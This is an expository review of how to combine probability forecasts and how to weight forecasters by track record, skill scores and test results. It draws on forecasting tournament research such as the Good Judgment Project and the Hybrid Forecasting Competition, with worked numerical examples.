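# Selecting and Weighting Forecasters by Track Record and Other Traits to Improve Combined Probability Forecasts

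## Why the simple average is hard to beat

Forecast combination means merging several forecasts of the same event into one. An intelligence agency may ask thirty analysts how likely a ceasefire is by June, or a central bank may ask forty economists how likely a recession is next year. Their probabilities differ, and whoever runs the panel needs a single number. The oldest method is to take the average. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, traces the idea to Francis Galton, who observed in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to the true figure.

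The simple average, meaning the mean of all the probabilities with equal weights, is the benchmark for other ways of combining forecasts. The organiser of a panel usually also knows something about the forecasters, such as their track record (how accurate they have been on questions that have already resolved), how they did on a test, or how often they revise their forecasts. Using this information sometimes improves on the simple average, but the gains tend to be small.

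### Scoring and combining probabilities

A probability forecast is a number p between 0 and 1 for an event that either happens (outcome 1) or does not (outcome 0). The usual measure of its accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 and a forecast of 0.2 scores 0.64. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Some authors add the squared difference for the event not happening, which doubles every score.) The Brier score is also "proper", a term that Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) explain in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. This means that a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.7 gets the best expected score by reporting 0.7.

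If three forecasters give probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, their mean is 0.6 and their median, the middle value, is 0.7. One extreme forecast cannot move the median far. Another method converts each probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), averages them and converts the average back into a probability. The step from 0.98 to 0.99 is much larger in log-odds than the step from 0.50 to 0.51, so very confident forecasts affect the result more. Extremizing then moves the combined probability further from 0.5, usually by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1.

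| Method | Combined forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.600 | 0.160 | 0.360 |
| Median | 0.700 | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.635 | 0.133 | 0.403 |
| Average of log-odds, extremized by a factor of 1.5 | 0.696 | 0.092 | 0.485 |

One question cannot settle which method is best, because bolder forecasts score better if the event happens and worse if it does not. Over many questions, the mean and the median often score about the same. Wang and colleagues found little consensus on which is better for forecasts of quantities. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur and colleagues (2025) combined ten forecasts per question from an AI system. The mean scored 0.1140, the median 0.1138, and a mean that excluded the highest and lowest forecasts 0.1142.

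Extremizing can matter more, and the case for it depends on what the forecasters know. Satopää and colleagues give the example of a coin drawn at random from a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see one flip come up heads, and each correctly reports a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. If both saw the same flip, the right combined forecast is still 2/3. If they saw different flips, there is twice as much evidence and the right forecast is 4/5. Averaging the probabilities or the log-odds gives 2/3, but doubling the average log-odds gives 4/5. The reports are identical in both cases, so the organiser cannot tell from them how far to extremize.

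Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the right way to combine forecasts depends on how the forecasters' information is related. For forecasts of 0.3 and 0.8, the mean gives 0.55, averaging the log-odds gives 0.57, and multiplying the odds gives 0.63. The mean is correct if each forecast is right under a different interpretation of the situation and the two interpretations are equally likely. Multiplying the odds is correct if the forecasters started from even odds and then saw independent evidence. Real panels fall somewhere in between. Satopää and colleagues proved that, in their model, making an average slightly more extreme is more likely to improve it than to harm it whenever the forecasters differ in how much they know, though any particular adjustment can still do harm.

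Rules that favour some forecasters over others mostly fit one formula, the weighted average:

combined forecast = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_N p_N

The weights are zero or more and sum to 1. The simple average gives every forecaster a weight of 1/N. At the other extreme, the organiser gives a weight of 1 to the forecaster who looks best and 0 to everyone else. Intermediate rules either drop some forecasters and average the rest equally, or keep everyone but give some more weight than others. The organiser can also apply the same weights to log-odds.

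### Why averaging works

Return to the forecasts of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and suppose the event happens. The individual Brier scores are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.64, with a mean of 0.247. The average forecast, 0.6, scores 0.16. The difference of 0.087 is exactly the spread of the forecasts, that is, their mean squared distance from 0.6: (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.16)/3. This is no accident of the numbers chosen. For any set of forecasts and either outcome,

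mean individual score = score of the average + spread of the forecasts.

If the event had not happened, the individual scores would have averaged 0.447 and the mean forecast would have scored 0.36, again 0.087 better. The mean forecast therefore never scores worse than the panel members do on average. Its advantage grows as they disagree more, and would have been zero here if all three had said 0.6.

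However, the guarantee only compares the average with the typical member, and the best member may do far better. Here the person who said 0.9 scored 0.01. But the organiser has to choose before knowing the outcome, and if the event had failed, the person who said 0.2 would have been the best of the three. The guarantee is also specific to averaging probabilities. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that the proof does not apply to averaging log-odds. In an extreme case, if two people say 0.5 and 0.9999 and the event fails, their individual scores average about 0.62. The mean of their probabilities scores 0.56, but averaging their log-odds gives a probability of 0.99, which scores 0.98.

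Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, extended the comparison to weighted crowds. They call a crowd wise if its weighted average has an expected squared error no larger than that of one member drawn at random, where the draw may favour some members over others. Write C for the crowd's forecast, Xᵢ for member i's forecast, Y for the outcome and qᵢ for the chance of drawing member i. The crowd is wise exactly when

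E[(C − Y)²] ≤ q₁E[(X₁ − Y)²] + … + q_N E[(X_N − Y)²].

Each expected error equals the squared bias of the forecast, plus its variance, minus twice its covariance with the outcome, plus the variance of the outcome. On the left these terms describe the blend, where errors in opposite directions cancel before squaring, while on the right they describe each member separately, so no errors cancel between members. The condition allows members to be biased, unequally skilled or correlated with each other, but it requires the organiser to fix the weights in advance.

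If the draw is uniform, the simple average always satisfies the condition, by the identity above. If the draw favours skilled members, the simple average can fail. Take two unbiased forecasters with independent errors. The error variance of their simple average is a quarter of the sum of their error variances, so the average beats the better forecaster only if the worse one's variance is less than three times the better one's. Weights equal to the drawing probabilities always satisfy the condition, though, for the same reason that equal weights do under a uniform draw.

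Davis-Stober and colleagues also concluded that the most valuable person to add to a crowd is the one whose judgments differ most from everyone else's, even if that person is somewhat less skilled. They further concluded that, unless the organiser can identify the best member with certainty, a weighted crowd almost always beats relying on the apparent best, even when the members are biased. They reanalysed a sports betting experiment in which researchers had deliberately made the bettors more biased, and found that the crowd still beat its individual members, although its predictions were not very accurate.

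### The forecast combination puzzle

In practice, the simple average has kept beating weighted combinations, even though giving better forecasters more weight ought to help. The economists John Bates and Clive Granger derived the weights that minimise the combination's error in 1969. James Stock and Mark Watson named the simple average's success the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, and *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists examples going back to the early 1980s. Wang and colleagues describe the literature as unanimous that simple schemes are hard to beat. In the M4 competition, a large time-series forecasting contest, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series against far more elaborate entries. For forecasts by people, *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) reports only marginal improvements from advanced weighting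 and no agreement on the best method.

The simplest case goes a long way towards explaining this. Two forecasters are unbiased and make independent errors, with an error variance of 0.04 for the first and 0.05 for the second. With a weight w on the first, the combined error variance is

0.04w² + 0.05(1 − w)².

The best weight w on the first forecaster is 0.05/(0.04 + 0.05), or 0.556, which gives an error variance of 0.0222. Equal weights give 0.0225, so the ideal weights cut the squared error by only about 1.2%, even though the second forecaster's error variance is 25% larger than the first's. Most of the benefit comes from adding a second forecaster, since using the better one alone would give an error variance of 0.04, nearly twice that of the simple average.

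Suppose the organiser has to estimate the weight. The curve is symmetric around the best weight, 0.556, and equal weights are 0.056 away from it, so any estimate off by more than about 0.056 does worse than equal weights. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) showed more generally, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, that if the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts, the error variance of the combination rises by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Here the variance of the difference is 0.09, so the advantage over equal weights disappears once the estimated weight has a standard deviation of 0.056.

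Elliott and Liao (2025) show in *Combining Forecasts* that estimating weights for m forecasters by regression on T past outcomes raises the expected error, in the best case, by (m − 1)/T of the error under ideal weights. With two forecasters and 20 resolved questions, that is an increase of 5%. If ideal weights would reduce the simple average's error by only 1.25%, measured on the same base, the estimated weights would do about 4% worse than the simple average. They would need 80 questions to break even.

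Even 80 questions is optimistic for probability forecasts, because outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose 0.04 and 0.05 measure only how far each forecaster strays from the true probability, and chance adds a variance of 0.15, as it does for an event with a true probability of about 18% or 82%. The ideal weights still reduce the error by the same absolute amount, but the total error is much larger. By Elliott and Liao's formula, the break-even point then rises to about 620 questions, a number few human panels ever reach.

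Weights are harder to estimate reliably when forecasters' errors are correlated. Two forecasters who read the same news tend to be wrong together, so the ideal weights depend on the correlation between their errors as well as on who is more accurate. In this example, the formula gives the second forecaster a negative weight once the correlation exceeds about 0.89, according to a condition from Claeskens and colleagues. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes the puzzle to error in estimating weights from limited data and supports the common advice to ignore correlations when setting weights.

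This explanation works only if the possible gains from weighting are small. If good weights could halve the error, even noisy estimates of them would beat the simple average. Elliott and Liao therefore looked at how large the gains can plausibly be. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running quarterly survey of economists, forecasters of US economic growth had similar error variances and strongly correlated errors. When Elliott and Liao drew artificial panels at random with equal variances and no negative correlations, the ideal weights beat the simple average by less than 5% in the vast majority of cases. With seven forecasters and 100 past outcomes, nearly all the gains were smaller than the error added by estimating the weights. With 200 outcomes, 90% still were. They also took 6,648 groups of three real forecasters from the survey and estimated weights for each. On data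 not used to estimate the weights, the simple average was more accurate in about half the groups.

Elliott and Liao built their artificial panels from equally skilled members, which favours the simple average. The gains from unequal weights could be much larger in a panel that includes a few people who barely try. Even under their own assumptions, Elliott and Liao found that when the simple average does worst, the best policy is to discard some forecasters and average the rest.

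*Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization* (Lee and Lee, 2026) combined 119 simple statistical forecasts of each of five US economic series. Ordinary regression weights, estimated from 480 months of data, produced squared errors 14% to 106% larger than the simple average's. A more cautious method starts from the simple average and departs from it only where doing so has reduced past errors. One version beat the simple average on all five series one month ahead, by 1.5% to 13%, but lost its advantage on three of them at three months ahead. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), a neural network trained to combine two kinds of statistical forecast beat their equal-weight average in only about 49% to 59% of cases.

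Learned weights can help when there is enough data. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 shared subquestions, and learned the weights on separate training data. In 11 of the 16 groups they found a pair of weaker models whose weighted combination beat the strongest single model, and further tests showed that learning the weights mattered. These conditions were close to ideal, because only two weights had to be learned at a time and the records were far longer than most people ever build up. Weighting may also be unnecessary when the panel is large. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) presents weights based on past accuracy and closeness to the rest of the panel, which outperformed the simple average on retail sales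 and economic data. But it also proves that, as the panel grows, the method's error shrinks towards the same floor as the simple average's, and at the same rate.

The simple average may seem hard to beat partly because of how it is tested. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) showed that the usual statistical tests have little power to distinguish between two sets of weights on the same forecasts, because the variability of the forecasts themselves hides the difference. A failure to beat the simple average is therefore weak evidence that the weights are useless, though it is no reason to adopt them.

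### What a forecaster trait has to do

A trait such as past accuracy or a test result is useful for selecting or weighting forecasters only if it predicts how accurate they will be on questions they have not yet answered. A trait that only identifies who did well last year may reflect luck, or skill at a kind of question that will not come up again.

A trait also has to predict future accuracy well enough to outweigh the error introduced by estimating it. Many traits that pass the first test may fail this one. In forecasting tournaments studied in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), researchers ranked thirty forecasts on each question by indicators such as past accuracy and the quality of the written reasoning, then kept only the top ten or twenty. The measure of reasoning quality was less consistently useful for improving the crowd's forecast in this way.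 The effect of estimation error also depends on the rule for using the trait. Deciding whom to drop takes less precise information than setting thirty separate weights, and pulling the weights towards equality reduces the risk when the information is poor. For the two forecasters with error variances of 0.04 and 0.05, a trait would have to place the first one's weight between 0.50 and 0.61 to improve on equal weights.

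## Measuring a track record fairly

Past accuracy is the most obvious guide to future accuracy. To use it, an organiser has to summarise each person's forecasts on resolved questions as a single number. This is hard in real tournaments because people choose their questions, join late, forget to update and skip whole topics. A skill score adjusts a track record for these differences, usually by comparing each forecaster with others on the same questions.

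Most of the evidence comes from two geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The first ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of forecasters, won it. The second, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, began in 2017 and tested ways of combining human judgment with statistical models.

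### Raw scores

The simplest measure is a forecaster's average Brier score, but it is unfair when people answer different questions, because some questions are easier than others. A person who always forecasts an event's true probability b has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. Suppose one person answers only questions about rare events and knows nothing beyond the 5% base rate, while another answers only questions with a 50% base rate and averages 0.15 instead of 0.25. The second person has shown more skill, but their raw score is about three times worse.

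Even when everyone answers the same questions, average squared error mostly reflects performance on the uncertain ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than chance on the 50% questions averages about 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events but scores 0.15 on the 50% questions averages about 0.10, which is better. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the organiser wants the forecasters for, since the second forecaster did remove more squared error.

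Luck also affects the gap between two forecasters' scores. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that if two people's forecasts typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the gap between their average Brier scores over N questions is less than δ/√N. With a typical difference of 0.1 and 100 questions, the bound is 0.01, so a gap of more than 0.02 would be hard to attribute to chance. Real gaps are often much smaller. The author won one tournament by 0.002.

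### Comparing forecasters within each question

The usual remedy for differences in difficulty is to standardize. For each question, the organiser takes the mean and standard deviation of all the forecasters' Brier scores and computes

standardized score = (mean score on the question − forecaster's score) / standard deviation.

Positive standardized scores are better than average here, although some authors reverse the sign. A person's skill score is the average of their standardized scores on the questions they answered. On a hard question with a mean Brier score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, a score of 0.20 becomes +1. On an easy question with a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.02, a score of 0.05 becomes −1, even though 0.05 is a better raw score than 0.20.

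Dividing by the standard deviation means the score is no longer proper. Suppose the other forecasters say 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Their Brier scores have a standard deviation of about 0.033 if the event doesn't happen and about 0.131 if it does, so the same squared error counts about four times as much when it doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.2 would get the best expected standardized score by reporting about 0.06. Standardized scores can still be used to rank people after the event, but an organiser who pays or publicly ranks forecasters by them encourages forecasters to report probabilities they don't believe.

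Subtracting a difficulty estimate without dividing avoids the problem. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, used for its leaderboard until March 2026. The method subtracts an estimate of the question's difficulty from the Brier score and adds back the average difficulty of all questions. Since the forecaster's own report does not affect these two numbers, the score remains proper. (ForecastBench now ranks by a transformed version, 100 × (1 − √x), where x is the average adjusted score.)

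Neither method fully corrects for forecasters choosing which questions to answer. A question on Kazakh politics may attract only people who follow Kazakh politics, and a forecaster who does average work among them gets a standardized score of zero. The same forecaster might have scored well above average on a question that everyone answered.

### Late, stale and missing forecasts

Forecasting generally gets easier as a deadline approaches, so a person who waits until the last week will usually beat someone who committed to a forecast months earlier. The difference between their final scores is therefore weak evidence of who has better judgment.

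The Good Judgment Project therefore scored forecasters on every day that a question was open. If someone did not update, the latest forecast carried over to the next day. Days before a person's first forecast received the typical score of that person's peers, and so did questions the person skipped entirely. (Published accounts differ on the details. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, describe the filled-in score as the median of the peers' scores, while Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, describe it as the mean.)

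Suppose a question is open for ten days and the event happens. One forecaster says 0.6 on day 1 and never updates, for an average Brier score of 0.16. Another says 0.6 on day 1 and moves to 0.9 on day 6, scoring 0.16 for five days and 0.01 for five, an average of 0.085. A third first forecasts on day 6, at 0.9. If the first five days are filled in with the peers' typical score, say 0.20, this forecaster averages 0.105. The last two finished with the same forecast, but the one who forecast from day 1 scores better. The first forecaster, who never updated, scores worst.

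Filling in missing scores with the peers' score pulls forecasters who answer few questions towards the middle of the ranking. Skipping a question therefore hurts a strong forecaster's ranking and helps a weak one's.

Another approach compares each forecast with the crowd at the moment it was made. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* takes the median of the eleven preceding forecasts by other people and subtracts the forecaster's Brier score from the median's. Suppose an event happens. Someone who said 0.7 early on, when the median was 0.5, scores 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. Someone who said 0.9 just before the event, when the median was also 0.9, scores zero, although the later forecast has the better raw Brier score.

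The median is hard to beat. Of 55,463 Good Judgment Project forecasts, 43% beat it, 9% tied and 48% did worse, and the average score was −0.04. Someone who always copied the median would have scored 0 and outperformed the average participant. This measure therefore cannot distinguish someone with sound independent judgment from someone who copies the crowd's forecast.

### Item response models

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where a very easy maths problem helps separate weak students from average ones but not average students from excellent ones. It estimates each question's properties and each person's ability together, from all the answers. In forecasting, it can in principle correct for question difficulty, timing and self-selection at once, because people who answer several questions link those questions to each other.

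Atanasov and Himmelstein set out one version. It measures accuracy on a scale where a probability of 0.5 on what actually happened becomes 0, a probability of 0.84 becomes 1, and so on along the normal curve. The model is

accuracy = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)e^(−b₂t) + λθ + error,

where t is the time left until the question resolves. An average forecaster's expected accuracy is b₀ when the question is very far from resolution and b₁ just before it resolves, and b₂ sets how fast it changes between the two. The forecaster's skill is θ, scaled so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The factor λ measures how well the question separates skilled forecasters from unskilled ones.

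Suppose a question has b₀ = 0, b₁ = 1.5 and b₂ = 0.02 per day. Sixty days before resolution, the model predicts that an average forecaster will give the true outcome a probability of about 0.67. For someone one standard deviation more skilled, the prediction is about 0.80 if λ is 0.4, but only 0.69 if λ is 0.05. A good forecast is weak evidence of skill when λ is 0.05, so it has little influence on the estimate of θ.

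The evidence for item response scoring is mixed. SAGE, one of three research teams in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, used scores from the first 80 questions to resolve, along with test results, demographics and activity levels, to predict accuracy on the remaining 108. Its models explained 57% of the differences between forecasters with item response scores and 34% with simple standardized scores. Scores from a regression with terms for the person, the question and the time remaining brought this to 41%. The regression ran in seconds, whereas the item response models could take an hour or more. On questions held back for a final test, the regression and the item response models predicted accuracy about equally well.

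In Good Judgment Project data, however, Atanasov and Himmelstein found that item response scores were very stable but measured something different from ordinary accuracy. Scores from two random halves of a forecaster's questions correlated at 0.89. But scores from one half correlated at only 0.22 with standardized Brier scores on the other half, and at 0.60 with how close the person's first forecasts were to 0 or 1. The item response scores may therefore reflect boldness as much as accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein conclude that simpler scores may be the most practical choice in open tournaments, where most people answer a small share of the questions, and that item response models suit panels where nearly everyone answers nearly every question.

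### How stable skill is

To check whether a score reflects lasting skill, researchers score the same forecasters on two separate sets of questions and correlate the results. Estimates of the correlation range from 0.18 to 0.75.

| Data | Score | Questions compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, 515 forecasters | Standardized daily Brier score | Two random halves, about 21 questions each | 0.75 |
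| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, 326 volunteers | Accuracy on the normal-curve scale | Earlier and later half of one season | 0.36 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, 547 paid workers | Same | Earlier and later half of one season | 0.54 |
| Good Judgment Project, prediction polls | Rank by Brier score | Seasons 2 and 3; seasons 3 and 4 | 0.37; 0.44 |
| Good Judgment Project, prediction markets | Rank by earnings | Seasons 2 and 3; seasons 3 and 4 | 0.25; 0.18 |
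| Good Judgment Project, 2026 reanalysis | Standardized score × share of questions answered | Three pairs of adjacent seasons | 0.70 on average |

The half-sample figure of 0.75 comes from favourable conditions. Researchers included only people who had made at least two forecasts on at least ten questions, and both halves came from the same seasons, so if someone was especially diligent one winter, their scores rose in both halves. Effort seems to explain part of the stability. When Atanasov and Himmelstein repeated the analysis, the accuracy of people's last forecasts on each question was more stable (0.83) than the accuracy of their first forecasts (0.68).

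The Hybrid Forecasting Competition compared earlier questions with later ones, so people had time to change. Its volunteers also answered only 14 of 188 questions on average, or about seven per half. The paid workers answered about 55 each, which probably helps explain their higher figure.

The season-to-season correlations in the Good Judgment Project are also lower because Atanasov and colleagues left out the top 2% of forecasters, whom the project had promoted to separate "superforecaster" groups. Removing the best performers narrows the range of skill, which lowers the correlation even if each person's skill is unchanged. Atanasov and colleagues also left out people who dropped out or switched systems.

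In a prediction poll, forecasters state probabilities and receive Brier scores. In a prediction market, they buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, in this case with play money. Market earnings were less stable than poll scores, and the difference was clear between seasons 3 and 4. The Brier score on one question has a fixed worst value, but a single large bet can make up most of a trader's profit or loss for the season. An organiser who has only market earnings should therefore be more cautious about ranking ordinary traders.

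The figure of 0.70, from *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, is high partly because the score includes participation. The researchers multiplied each person's average standardized score by the share of the season's questions that the person answered, which is equivalent to scoring each skipped question as zero, the average. If two equally skilled people both average 0.30 each season, but one always answers 90% of the questions and the other 10%, their adjusted scores are 0.27 and 0.03 every season. This gap is stable but reflects only how much they took part. The study also filtered people by activity, not rank, so the top forecasters presumably stayed in the sample.

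These correlations are for accuracy averaged over many questions. For individual forecasts, the same study found a correlation of only 0.13 between the previous season's accuracy and performance against the running median. A good forecaster will still sometimes look wrong, because events they give a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten.

### Luck and short records

In January 2006 the *Wall Street Journal* published forecasts from a panel of roughly 50 economists. Sung Won Sohn had been the most accurate of them over the previous six months, but *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick) reports that Sohn's forecasts for the first half of 2006 ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation.

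Sohn may still have been skilled. The top forecaster out of 50 was probably both skilled and lucky, and because the luck does not carry over, their next score tends to be closer to average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If accuracy in one period has a correlation of 0.4 with accuracy in the next, and scores follow a normal distribution, the leader of a panel of 50 will finish in the bottom half next time about one time in six. If the correlation is 0.2, this will happen about one time in three.

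Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each score towards the group average, and pulling harder when the record is short. A standard formula is

shrunken score = observed score × n/(n + k),

where n is the number of resolved questions the person answered. The fraction n/(n + k) is the reliability of the score, meaning the share of its variance that comes from lasting differences in skill. The constant k is the variance of luck on a single question divided by the variance of skill. A correlation of 0.75 between halves of about 21.5 questions implies that k = 21.5 × 0.25/0.75, or roughly 7.

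Suppose one forecaster has been 0.60 standard deviations better than average on 5 questions, and another 0.40 better on 40 questions.

| Questions answered | Observed score | Reliability, n/(n + 7) | Shrunken score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.34 |

The forecaster with the longer record, of 40 questions, now narrowly ranks first. Standardized scores have a variance of 1 on each question, so with k = 7, skill accounts for one eighth of that variance and luck for the rest. The shrunken scores then have standard errors of about 0.14 for the longer record and 0.27 for the shorter one, and there is only about a 62% chance that the forecaster with the longer record is better.

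The formula assumes that each person's skill is constant, that skill and luck are both roughly normally distributed, and that luck on one question is independent of luck on another. Tournaments often violate the last assumption. Ten questions about the same war may provide little more evidence than two or three unrelated ones, in which case n should be smaller. The formula also assumes that future questions will resemble past ones and that everyone belongs to one population with a common average. If half the panel are trained analysts and half are students, the organiser should shrink each person's estimated skill towards the average of their own group.

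k is uncertain. The same calculation with the Hybrid Forecasting Competition figures, using the average number of questions per half, gives about 12 for the volunteers and 23 for the paid workers. With k = 23, the two scores in the example shrink to 0.11 and 0.25. Their order stays the same for any k above about 3, so the organiser can rank these two people without knowing k precisely. The size of the gap matters more if the organiser uses the scores as weights.

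### When past accuracy overtakes tests

When a tournament starts, nobody has a track record, so the organiser has to rely on other information, such as tests taken before forecasting. SAGE examined how quickly past accuracy becomes more useful than this information. Its 2018 volunteers first took about 50 minutes of tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. Researchers then sorted the 188 questions by resolution date and estimated forecasters' skill after every 10 resolved questions, up to 80. At each point they measured how much the tests, demographics and past performance each helped to predict accuracy on the final 108 questions.

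Test results and demographics together explained about 14% of the differences between forecasters. Past performance, which included activity as well as accuracy, became the strongest group of predictors after only 20 questions had resolved. Until about 40 had resolved, however, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted future accuracy better than their skill score did. This may be because each volunteer answered few questions, so 20 resolved questions could mean only a handful of scores per person.

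SAGE repeated the exercise in 2019 with 398 questions, using paid workers who had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session. Skill scores were the best performance measure from the start, probably because everyone was similarly active, which made activity less informative. But the predictions improved more slowly than they had with the volunteers. After 80 resolved questions, the models explained 35% of the differences between forecasters, compared with 57% among the volunteers, and they needed 200 questions to reach 53%.

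Better measurement of individuals did not improve combined forecasts much. When SAGE weighted the 2018 volunteers by their predicted skill, every version beat the unweighted combination, by 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations of accuracy. Item response scores added 0.07 over simple standardized scores. Adding past accuracy to weights that already used the tests brought a significant gain only with item response scores, and that gain was 0.02. In 2019, past accuracy added more to the tests, but the choice among the three skill scores made no significant difference.

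## Judging forecasters who have no track record

A new panel has no resolved questions to score, and a panel that forecasts events decades away will have few for years. The organiser can still learn something about its members from test results, CVs and self-descriptions before anyone makes a forecast. Within weeks, while the questions are still open, the organiser can also see how people revise and explain their forecasts.

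Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 correlations between forecasters' characteristics and their accuracy from 16 manuscripts. Excluding measures of past accuracy, the median absolute correlation was 0.20. A correlation of 0.20 explains 4% of the variance in accuracy. If the organiser picks two people at random, and the trait and accuracy are both normally distributed, the person who does better on the trait will be more accurate about 56% of the time. With a correlation of 0.75, the highest for past accuracy, this rises to 77%.

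Atanasov and Himmelstein then tested many of the traits again on 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters. For habits such as updating, they measured the habit on a random half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half. In the table, a positive correlation means people with more of the trait were more accurate.

| Trait | Measure | Correlation in earlier studies | Correlation in the reanalysis |
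|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and numeracy | Short tests with right answers | 0.09 to 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Coherence | Test of whether a person's probabilities fit together | 0.39 to 0.50 | Not tested |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Questionnaire | 0.00 to 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Conscientiousness | Questionnaire | None found | −0.13 |
| Political knowledge | Multiple-choice quiz | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Education | Highest degree | 0.03 to 0.13 | About 0 |
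| Self-rated expertise | Five-point scale in the reanalysis | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Number of questions attempted | Count | −0.07 | −0.25 |
| Time spent forecasting | Time on the platform | 0.30 | Not tested |
| Frequent updating | Distinct forecasts per question | 0.32 to 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Small updates | Average change between forecasts | 0.45 to 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Bold first forecasts | Distance from 50% | None found | 0.15 |

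The earlier studies used different people and questions, so small differences between rows mean little. For example, a tournament that admitted only people with an IQ above 140 would find almost no link between IQ and accuracy. Correlations with accuracy also grow as forecasters are scored on more questions. For the paid workers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, luck and skill contributed equally to a score after about 23 questions. At that rate, a trait that correlates 0.30 with true skill would correlate only 0.20 with accuracy on 20 questions and 0.27 with accuracy on 100.

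### Tests and questionnaires

Reasoning tests are the most consistent guide before forecasting starts. The Cognitive Reflection Test uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The Berlin Numeracy Test uses probability problems, and other tests involve completing a series of numbers or shapes. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence measured before a tournament consistently predicted accuracy in it.

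These tests overlap, so using more of them helps little. In the reanalysis, a combination of four tests correlated 0.27 with accuracy, while a combination of the two free ones, without the two commercial tests, correlated 0.28. Employment rules can also restrict employers' use of intelligence tests.

Questionnaires about thinking style did worse. The best of them, on actively open-minded thinking, asks people whether they look for evidence against their own views. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.15 among the Hybrid Forecasting Competition's volunteers but zero among its paid workers. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) drew a more famous distinction between "hedgehogs", who see the world through one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Tetlock's foxes gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time.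 In the Good Judgment Project, the correlation between fox-hedgehog scores and accuracy was below 0.1 and not statistically significant. The questionnaire's internal consistency was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect, and this alone would weaken any correlation. Atanasov and Himmelstein add that once a trait becomes well known, people learn which answers make them look good.

Knowledge quizzes are harder to fake, but their correlations with forecasting accuracy were only 0.10 to 0.20. Some quizzes also ask people how sure they are of each answer. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, overconfidence on the quiz predicted poor forecasts slightly better than the number of wrong answers did (correlations of 0.14 to 0.15, against 0.10 to 0.11). In two Good Judgment Project seasons, however, the number of correct answers predicted accuracy at least as well as the measures that used confidence. Cooke's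 classical method calculates experts' weights from their answers to test questions.

### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (2024), Mark Himmelstein and colleagues tried to build a better test by choosing tasks that resemble forecasting. Their test takes an hour and combines cognitive tasks with real forecasting questions. Some of the cognitive tasks check whether people use base rates and whether they revise a probability correctly when they get new evidence. The researchers chose the forecasting questions so that people who take the test at different times get comparable scores.

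The test explained 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of 0.87. This is far higher than for any trait in the table, but the test includes real forecasting questions, which take weeks to resolve. An earlier version explained more than 60%, and its cognitive tasks alone explained about 40%. The figure for the cognitive tasks is the relevant one for an organiser who needs an answer on the first day. SAGE's tests and demographic data explained only 14% among its volunteers, perhaps because people who volunteer for a forecasting tournament already resemble each other. A figure as high as 75% is possible only if the accuracy scores contain little luck or the researchers corrected for it.

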